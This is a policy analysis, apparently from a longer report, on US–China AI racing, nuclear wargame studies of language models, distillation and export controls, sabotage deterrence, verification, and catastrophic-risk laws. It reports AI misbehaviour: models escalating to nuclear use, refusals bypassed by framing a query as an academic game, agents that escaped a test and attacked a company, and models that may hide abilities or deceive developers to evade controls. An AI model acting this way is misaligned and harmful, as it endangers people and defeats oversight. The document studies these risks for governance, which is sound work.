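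A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, where e measures hostility. Everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two states, and neither knows how capable either of them is. If one state lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The expected cost is ε/2, because the state wins half the time and then runs a slightly higher risk of disaster. Neither state has a reason to change its safety when the gain equals the cost:

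se/µ = 1/2, so s = µ/(2e)

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(2e), or zero if µ is at least 2e.

With µ = 0.8 and e = 0.8, both states choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Each state's expected payoff is 0.30. Each would get 0.60 if both chose complete safety, a level of 1, but either could then do better by cheating. A state that cut its safety to 0.9 while its rival stayed at 1 would win about 62% of the time, which would raise its payoff to 0.63 and lower its rival's to 0.49.

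Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when the teams know more. The table applies their formulas to two states with µ = 0.8.

| Hostility (e) | Risk if neither knows any capabilities | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0% | 62% | 42% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 70% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 60% | 73% | 73% |

Less hostility makes the race safer in every column. Knowledge of capabilities makes it more dangerous, because a state that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its own safety to stay ahead. Extra competitors can also make the race more dangerous. When µ and e are both 0.8 and no state knows its own or its rivals' capabilities, going from two states to five raises the risk from 50% to 80%.

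### How well the model fits the United States and China

The American and Chinese governments both care who leads in AI, as the model assumes. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence wrote in March 2026 that leadership in AI gives the United States a "first-mover advantage" and that China aims to replace it as the global leader by 2030.

The assumption that one side wins outright fits AI competition less well. Chinese open-weight models follow the best American ones within months, and there is no obvious point at which either side would have won. The assumption would fit better if AI began to improve itself so quickly that a lead of a few months became decisive.

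The race also has more than two competitors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working towards artificial general intelligence. American companies also race one another, so a truce between the United States and China would remove only part of the pressure.

States in the model choose once and can't make agreements, whereas real governments watch each other for years. Openness can show them that a rival is close behind, but also that it is keeping its promises. The finding that ignorance of rivals' progress is safer is therefore a poor argument for secrecy, which also makes it harder for the public to debate the risks.

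*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe development brought faster progress and higher immediate pay, but the player's risk of loss built up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players' early choices, their opponents' behaviour and the fear of falling behind all pushed them towards unsafe development, so their appetite for risk only partly explained their choices. However, a player's unsafe choices endangered only that player, while an AI disaster could harm both countries in a race. Presidents also have advisers and much more to lose than the volunteers did.

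In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute that racing is each state's best choice whatever its rival does. They argue that governments overestimate what they would gain from winning, and that when one country races, its opponents become more likely to race too.

American intelligence agencies use similar reasoning about satellites. ODNI's 2026 assessment predicts that better American satellites will create a "security dilemma" for competitors and probably encourage them to pursue new weapons. A security dilemma arises when one country's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. The assessment's two pages on AI describe American leadership as an advantage and China as the most capable competitor, but don't apply this reasoning. The assessment does call for people to keep control of AI, and warns that its military uses carry risks that need careful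 engineering before wide deployment.

NATO published a summary of its revised AI strategy in July 2024. It wanted protection against adversaries' use of AI, including for disinformation, and an alliance-wide network for testing military systems. The summary did not estimate how likely these threats were.

### AI in a crisis

In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system mistakenly reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had only minutes to decide whether the warning was real. He doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with so few missiles and reported a false alarm.

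AI could have helped Petrov by checking other sensors faster than any person. It could also have given him a confident but wrong answer, and his superiors might have allowed less time for the decision because the analysis was so quick. According to ODNI, AI has already influenced targeting and sped up decisions in recent conflicts.

Researchers use war games to study how language models behave in a crisis, because nobody can safely test them in a real one. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early results. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had models run invented nations. Most models escalated, often suddenly, and a few games ended with the use of nuclear weapons. In a game about a conflict between the United States and China, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts and that small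 changes to the scenario altered the models' choices.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced a move and separately chose its actual one, so it could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time. To imitate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a move with a more aggressive one and notified only the side that had made it. The table shows how often each model reached three levels of escalation.

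| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The figures in the last column come from three games. Gemini chose all-out war once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the accident rule escalated a choice that was already extreme.

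No model ever chose any of the eight options ranging from a minor concession to surrender, even when it was losing badly. Threats led to further escalation more often than to compliance.

Time pressure seems to have mattered a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne cautions that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. The games also required a winner, which may have made compromise less attractive to the models than it would be to a real government.

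Jensen and colleagues tested models on single decisions instead of long games. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, and the researchers put different real countries in them and varied the wording. Eight models answered each version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model could do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons.

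The models chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. They chose to threaten nuclear use in 8–22% of answers, depending on the model. The country being advised affected the answers more than the wording did. Models picked a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This difference isn't necessarily bias, since some countries do threaten to use nuclear weapons early.

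A model that rarely chooses nuclear use in any single decision can still be dangerous in a long crisis. If it had an independent 2% chance of choosing nuclear use each turn, it would have a 28% chance of doing so at least once in 16 turns, about the average length of Payne's games. Payne found far higher rates, so the opponent's moves and the rules of the game probably explain much of the difference.

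The most useful finding for military buyers is that the answers were inconsistent. When a model was asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice.

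Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models in a game where only one side had nuclear weapons. Some were far less likely to recommend a strike when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Several models refused when asked directly whether to launch a strike, but all nine took part when the question was presented as a move in an academic game. A refusal in a safety test may therefore be a poor guide to how a model would behave inside a military planning tool.

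None of these experiments shows what a president would do with such advice. People might ignore a reckless recommendation, or they might trust it because the same system had been right repeatedly. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers to the same scenarios, so they could not tell whether experts would threaten nuclear force less often than the models or agree with each other more.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

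Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. They are the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. The exceptions are North Korea and Israel. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made this commitment together in November 2024.

The promise covers the final decision but not necessarily the analysis behind it. A president with six minutes and one AI-written summary is formally in control but can hardly check whether it is right. A stronger commitment might require early-warning staff to confirm an attack from sources that don't rely on the same AI system.

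Governments may also be tempted to weaken the promise. Payne cites research suggesting that automated nuclear threats could be more believable because they leave people less room to back down. Other countries can't inspect the software in a nuclear command system, so they would have to trust any promise about it.

### Accidents that look like attacks

Human control doesn't help much if leaders misunderstand what has happened. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked another American company. If an American developer's agents attacked a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might reasonably suspect that Washington had ordered the attack.

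China and the US agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also started a regular dialogue on AI. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the leaders' summit that month ended without a formal AI agreement.

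A channel would let an American official tell Beijing quickly that the agents had escaped and that engineers were shutting them down. But a government that had ordered the attack could send the same message. The channel would be more useful if officials first used it for minor incidents, so each side could compare the other's reports with what it already knew.

### Theft, distillation and open release

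An advantage in AI is hard to keep, because spies can steal a model's weights and some developers publish theirs. Companies can also copy some of a stronger model's abilities without seeing its weights. In this process, called distillation, they send the model a large number of questions and train their own model to produce similar answers.

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of large-scale distillation. The American agencies believe the companies extracted billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) through millions of requests, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and used intermediaries called "transfer stations" to hide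 where requests came from.

The agencies say this is the core of the six companies' development strategy. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data.

The advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. However, Anthropic did not release Claude Sonnet 4.5 until September 2025, and R1 had come out early that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the error makes it harder to judge how much distillation contributed to the original ones.

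The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research method, but they object that these companies evaded restrictions and broke American companies' terms of use.

The agencies want American companies to share information about suspicious accounts and to subtly alter the answers those accounts receive. This could make distillation less worthwhile. It could also harm wrongly suspected customers, who would get worse answers without knowing it.

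### Export controls on both sides

The United States restricts China's access to the advanced chips that developers use to train frontier models. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), these controls have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, although Chinese companies are finding ways around them. One way is distillation, because a company that can copy another model's answers needs less compute for its own research.

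On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. It would also ban exports of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure.

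China's commerce ministry said the draft controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, including by AI that writes and modifies malicious software on its own. But they don't cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website or app, and they exempt technology that is already public. They would therefore do little to stop a criminal from using an existing Chinese model, though they would do more to stop a Chinese company from transferring sensitive technology to a foreign partner.

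According to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*, China's proposed revision to its export controls is routine and not directed at any country. AsiaOne, citing an earlier Reuters story, reports that Chinese officials had also discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced AI models. Such limits might slow the spread of dangerous capabilities, but they would leave foreign users more dependent on American companies.

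### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed another way to prevent one country from gaining overwhelming power. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that a state would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, and that the expectation of sabotage should deter such bids. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

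Spies would first watch the rival's project. If it looked dangerous, they might secretly corrupt its training data or disrupt a training run. The state could then launch overt cyber attacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally physical strikes. To keep this from turning into a wider war, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear in advance how they would respond, build large data centres far from cities and allow some inspection.

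A bid for dominance would be hard to detect, because a company training a better chatbot may use the same chips as one training a system to win a war. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival has a 5% chance of making such a bid in a given year, and that intelligence agencies detect 80% of real bids but also raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. Only about 30% of their warnings would be correct, and the rest would lead a government to consider sabotaging an ordinary project.

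Nuclear deterrence depends less on this kind of judgement, because a country can still retaliate from submarines after a nuclear attack. But a country that waits until its rival has superintelligence may be too late to stop it, so it has to act before then, on uncertain evidence.

Sabotage might also fail. A developer can keep copies of its weights in several places, spread training across many sites or move its computers underground. It might repair the damage in a few weeks and continue in greater secrecy. A missile strike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could also start the war the policy was supposed to prevent.

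Supporters can reply that most sabotage would be secret and far less dangerous than a missile strike, and that even a modest chance of losing a project worth billions might discourage a government from starting it. This argument works best if each side believes the other can disrupt its work but will do so only in extreme cases. If a state thinks sabotage is likely whatever it does, it has little reason to hold back.

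### What it would take to verify an agreement

A government that agreed to limit its AI would want to know that its rival was keeping to the same limit. Suppose an agreement banned training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. A single chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take about 2.9 million days to reach that limit. With 100,000 of these chips, a developer could reach it in 29 days, but with 1,000 it would take almost eight years.

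Inspectors could therefore concentrate on large sites. A data centre with 100,000 chips uses more than 100 megawatts of power. Satellite images can show its buildings and cooling equipment, but not whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. The two countries would also have to keep lowering the limit as algorithms improved.

Inspectors need evidence from inside a data centre to find out what its chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes one method, in which chips would occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the model they were training. The developer would later show inspectors a record of the training that matched the fingerprints, and inspectors could repeat small parts of the training to check that the record was genuine.

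The next table shows how far governments have got.

| What an agreement needs | What exists |
|---|---|
| A list of where advanced chips are | Export records and satellite images, but smuggled and Chinese-made chips are harder to count |
| Evidence of what the chips are doing | Technical proposals, but no agreed system |
| Tests of what a model can do | AISI and others run them, though companies take part voluntarily |
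| Inspectors with a right of entry | None for AI |
| A way to raise concerns | The US–China incident channel |

Governments have some experience with inspections from nuclear treaties. Under New START, which expired in February 2026, American and Russian inspectors could make up to 18 site visits a year. Inspecting AI would be harder because models, unlike warheads, can be copied over the internet. Inspectors would also see commercial secrets, which American companies would be reluctant to show to officials from a country whose firms they accuse of copying their models.

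The US and Chinese governments have begun to discuss a few of the easier issues. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests could help both countries recognise the same danger, though they wouldn't reveal a model that either country had hidden.

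### Race ahead or negotiate?

On 19 November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen to set "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports. Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China. The two decisions reflect different readings of the same facts, but they don't necessarily conflict, since a government can slow a rival down while negotiating with it.

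| Fact | Case for racing ahead | Case for negotiating limits |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals can copy models within months | Guard the models and move faster | A lead this short isn't worth a disaster |
| Each country fears falling behind | Slowing down alone gives the lead away | Both would gain by slowing down together |
| Nobody can yet verify an agreement | The other side could cheat | Work on verification should start now |
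| AI might bring a decisive military advantage | Get it before the rival does | The rival might attack to prevent it |

An example with invented numbers, based on the payoffs in the race model, shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose the United States has a 70% chance of winning if both countries race, and whichever country wins has a 20% risk of causing a disaster. If the United States slows down alone, its risk falls to 10%, but its chance of winning falls to 40%. If China slows down too, both countries' risks are 10% and the United States again has a 70% chance of winning. Hostility is 0.8, as before.

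| What happens | Risk of disaster | American payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 20% | 0.61 |
| The United States slows down alone | 16% | 0.46 |
| Both slow down | 10% | 0.68 |

If China will race regardless of what the United States does, the United States does better by racing too. But it should slow down if it thinks the chance that China will follow is more than about two in three. At a hostility of 0.5, a chance of just under one in two would be enough. Two advisers who agree about every fact in the table could therefore recommend opposite policies because one thinks China is slightly more likely to follow.

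Some evidence could narrow this disagreement. If Chinese models fell further behind after American companies blocked distillation, a lead would look easier to protect and racing more worthwhile. If they kept pace, the United States would have less to lose by slowing down. Researchers could also check whether developers spend less time testing their models when a rival releases a better one, which would show how much racing reduces safety.

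The chance that China would follow is the hardest number to estimate, and governments can learn about it only through small trials. For example, each country could let the other's inspectors check the records of one training run at one data centre. A refusal would strengthen the case for racing. A successful visit would provide weak evidence about secret sites, but it would show whether the method works and give both governments a reason to try it at a second data centre.

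## Laws that define catastrophic and systemic risk

The United States and China have no agreement that lets either country inspect how the other's companies train their models, but some governments require AI companies to assess their own models and report the results. These laws have to define the risk so that companies know which harms to look for and which models to check.

The European Union, California and New York have defined catastrophic or systemic risk in law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has too. China has a voluntary national framework and some binding rules on public AI services. Neither the UK nor the US Congress has passed a law defining these risks.

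### The definitions

The EU's AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes from a general-purpose model's "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because so many people use the model or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the products that other companies build on the model.

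The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk is too broad for a company to test against, so the EU's 2025 Code of Practice names four risks that developers of the most capable general-purpose models should always assess. They are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyber attacks, loss of human control over the model, and harmful manipulation of people.

California's lawmakers used numbers. Under SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

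- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human supervision
- evade the control of its developer or user

New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that addressed "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul then had the act rewritten. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the final version shares some key definitions with California's law.

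China's AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, sorts risks by whether they come from the technology, its uses or its wider effects on society. It covers loss of control over AI and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but sets no minimum number of deaths for a risk to count as catastrophic.

| Law or framework | Harm that counts | Models covered | Status in December 2026 |
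|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Significant effects on the market, health, safety, rights or society | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations; the Commission can add others | In force, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Above 10²⁶ operations | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Close to California's | Frontier models | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
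| China's framework | A long list, from illegal content to loss of control | No compute threshold | Voluntary |

"Catastrophic" has no settled meaning. The top band for deaths in the British risk register starts above 1,000, and the experts in the Delphi study used a threshold of a million. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 50 people, which is sensible for a law that makes companies look for danger early, but a company's report under it is not comparable with the British register or the Delphi study.

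Under China's binding rules, by contrast, officials mostly check models for forbidden content. Since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public has needed a security assessment if the service could sway public opinion or mobilise people. To meet the technical standard for these assessments, a model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The standard lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values". Chinese officials therefore check many models before the public can use them, which neither Brussels nor California does.

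### One model under the EU rules

Imagine a company that trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to correct the parameters:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

The company then uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at practice tasks. This adds 2 × 10²⁵ operations, for a total of 5.6 × 10²⁵.

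If a model's training compute is above the threshold in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, and the company has two weeks to notify the European Commission. The company can argue that the model is harmless despite its size, but according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), it must base that argument on what the model can do.

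Suppose the company accepts the classification and has signed the Code of Practice, which is voluntary but offers a recognised way to comply. Its staff consider the four named risks and look for others. They write scenarios for each risk, much as British officials do for the risk register. In one scenario, a gang uses the model to break into a water company.

Next, staff and outside testers run capability evaluations. The model breaks into a small, weakly defended network in 4 of 10 runs. The company compares this result with the risk tiers it defined earlier in its safety framework. Under that framework, it may not release such a model without further safeguards.

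Engineers therefore train the model to refuse requests for attacks, monitor suspicious accounts and tighten security around the model's weights. They repeat the tests, and managers decide that the remaining risk is acceptable. By the time of release, the company sends the Commission's AI Office a report with the test results and the reasons for its decision. If something serious goes wrong later, the company must report it within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

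The company did not need permission to release its model. It also wrote its own risk tiers, so a more cautious competitor could get the same test results and decide not to release. The European Commission can object afterwards if it finds the company's reasoning poor. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

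It is unclear how often these powers will be used. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit's staff at 36. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for companies whose models pose systemic risk. By October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and funding of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

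### Which harms the laws cover

The British risk register's scenario of an attack on a water company shows how the EU and Californian definitions differ. Under the EU code, a model that helped would pose a cyber risk, whoever directed the attack. In California, it would probably not count as a catastrophic risk if a human gang directed the attack, even if 100 people died, because SB 53 covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human supervision. People were behind the attacks that Britain's NCSC saw in autumn 2026.

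The words "single incident" also exclude many harms. If criminals used a model to steal $10,000 from each of a million people, the loss would be $10 billion, but a lawyer could argue that it came from a million incidents.

| Risk | EU AI Act and code | California's SB 53 | China's framework and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety | Weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control | The same, with narrower conditions | Yes, though binding tests concentrate on content |
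| Trust in information | Harmful manipulation | No | Yes, combined with political censorship |
| Concentration of power | One of several examples of further risks to consider | No | Mainly dependence on foreign chips and software |
| International security | Excludes military and national security uses | Excludes lawful federal activity | Mostly through the spread of weapons knowledge |

New York's law probably has the same gaps as California's, given how closely it follows the same text.

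None of these laws does much about concentration of power. The EU code comes closest, but it relies on companies to judge whether their own success endangers society, and few will conclude that it does. SB 53 would not cover the secret loyalties described by Davidson and colleagues, because a model that serves an executive who wants to seize power hasn't evaded its developer's control. A president who used AI to gain power by legal means would fall under the exemption for lawful federal activity.

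California's incident reporting rules are also narrow. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, or if the model deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. No injuries were reported when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so the law might not have required the company to report the attack.

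In Europe, the problem was that the Commission could not yet enforce its rules. Brando Benifei, who led work on the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

### Compute thresholds

Lawmakers chose compute because a company can estimate it before training starts and because, for years, the models that used the most were also the most capable. That link between compute and capability has weakened. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. According to a clarification from Anthropic, relayed in the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the total includes reinforcement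 learning, a stage of training that California's law also counts.

Models below SB 53's threshold are not "frontier models" under the law, however capable they are. A developer that has trained at least one model above the threshold must publish a safety framework, but only its models above the threshold need transparency reports and incident reports. The law encourages incident reports for the developer's other models but does not require them. A developer that has never trained a model above the threshold has no duties under the law.

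SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who report a catastrophic danger. Unlike the law's reporting requirements for companies, this protection covers every foundation model, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. An engineer could therefore lawfully warn the attorney general about a model that the company didn't have to report on.

SB 53's compute threshold now excludes some of the best models in the world. For now this matters little in practice, since Anthropic and its main rivals publish safety reports on smaller models anyway. But lawmakers passed SB 53 because they did not want to depend on companies' goodwill, and for these models they still do. New York's law probably has the same problem, although the state's new office can write rules.

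The EU is better protected because its compute threshold is ten times lower and the Commission can also designate models below it. The criteria for doing so include the number of parameters and the size and quality of the training data (Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*), but officials would first have to notice the model. China's framework has no compute threshold, so it is unaffected.

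Better algorithms will widen the gap. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and fall below the EU's threshold in about 15 months.

The thresholds will also cover more and more models that have become ordinary. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103–306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Raising the threshold would exempt more ordinary models but miss even more of the efficient ones, and lowering it would do the reverse.

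### Alternatives to counting operations

California's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can check this. The table compares the main options on both criteria.

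| Measure | Known before training? | Can outsiders check it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | Roughly | With difficulty | Misses efficient models |
| Compute relative to the largest training run | Only if rivals disclose theirs | With difficulty | Drops older models that are still dangerous |
| Company revenue or spending | Yes | Mostly, from accounts | Unrelated to what a model can do |
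| Pretraining loss | Companies can forecast it | Only with access | Ignores reinforcement learning |
| Combined benchmark score | No | Yes, after release | Companies can train for the tests |
| Tests of dangerous capabilities | No | Only with access | Slow, and a model may hide its abilities |

Compute does worse on the second test than lawmakers probably expected. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of compute for Anthropic's models have typically been too high, so outsiders could easily have believed that SB 53 covered models it didn't.

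Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that each company set limits based partly on loss, and not cross a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in response but warned that basing a limit on loss has drawbacks. Two models with the same loss could differ greatly in hacking ability, because much of that skill can come from reinforcement learning.

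Ho and colleagues combine many benchmarks into a single scale that can be used to compare models even when they have no benchmarks in common. This scale would track general ability much better than compute does, but it would still be a poor guide to a specialised model that was excellent at designing pathogens and mediocre at most other things.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended that regulators update compute thresholds and use other measures alongside them. Recent evidence makes the case for a second measure much stronger. A law could use a company's spending on AI to decide whether it has duties, then require short tests for dangerous capabilities on every model the company releases or uses heavily itself. Michigan's House Bill 4668 already proposes a spending threshold. According to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, the bill would cover any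 developer that spent $100 million in a year and at least $5 million on one model. A small team that cheaply copied a stronger model would still fall below any threshold based on size or money.

### Companies' objections and the case for the duties

The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, warned that compute thresholds would label harmless models as risky and overlook small models that do real damage (Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law*). Kaplan's figures support the point about small models. However, the group opposed SB 53 altogether, while its warning is only an argument for a better threshold.

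Companies also object to vague duties. Meta refused to sign the EU's code in 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Hochul had a similar complaint about New York's bill, writing that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). The complaint has some merit, since nobody can say exactly when a risk to "society as a whole" becomes systemic. But precise rules can leave gaps. A supervised attack on a water supply can fall outside SB 53's definition because that definition is precise.

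A third complaint is that every state may write its own rules. An executive order of December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a light national standard, and warns against "50 discordant" sets of rules (DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025)). New York's rewrite of the RAISE Act removed much of the conflict with California, but New York still gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually gives them 15 days.

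Industry pressure has shaped both California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Lawmakers weakened SB 53 after lobbying, according to Winshell (2025) in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's final act dropped third-party audits and whistleblower protection and lowered the fines.

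The strongest argument for these duties is that they produce evidence. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) argues that governments know too little to write detailed rules and that companies hold much of the expertise. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own precautions, makes them publish the evidence and gives officials a way to check their claims. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. These summaries could be valuable because several of the agents that caused trouble in 2026 ran on unreleased models.

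Two features of SB 53 weaken this argument. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, so most researchers will see only an anonymized yearly summary. Large developers can also be fined for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise little. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, whereas the EU could fine a company with €20 billion in turnover €600 million.

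*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent tests during training as well as before release. It also recommends giving the state the power to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. If the legislature passes these proposals, companies could no longer decide alone what risk is acceptable, which SB 53 and the EU code both allow.

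## How assessments changed policy in the United Kingdom and the United States

The UK and US national governments have no AI law like the EU's or California's, but both have changed their AI policy several times since 2023. A change that follows an assessment may still have another cause, such as an accident, an election or rivalry with China. To judge whether the assessment caused the change, it helps to know what it found, who learned of it, what the government decided and what then changed.

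### How Britain got its institute

The founding of AISI looks like a simple success for risk assessment. British officials described the risks of frontier AI in October 2023, governments discussed them at Bletchley Park in November, and Britain set up an institute to test models.

ChatGPT's sudden success and a series of public warnings explain the UK government's decision to create the AI Safety Institute better than its paper on the risks of frontier AI does. The institute grew out of a £100 million taskforce on large AI models, which the government announced in April 2023, six months before it published the paper. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the institute in the same week that the paper appeared. One of the warnings came in May 2023, when the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear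 war.

The paper probably also had a smaller effect on the summit itself. It gave the delegations a common description of the problem, and 28 countries, including China and the United States, then signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm.

AISI was the first public body set up by any state to work on the safety of advanced AI, according to Rough (2026), in *AI safety*. It gave ministers their own experts, now more than 100. AISI is part of the government, and no Act of Parliament gives it legal powers, so it can't make a company hand over a model, delay a release or pay a fine. It still relies on promises like the one the leading developers made at Bletchley to let governments test their models.

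### The law that Britain didn't pass

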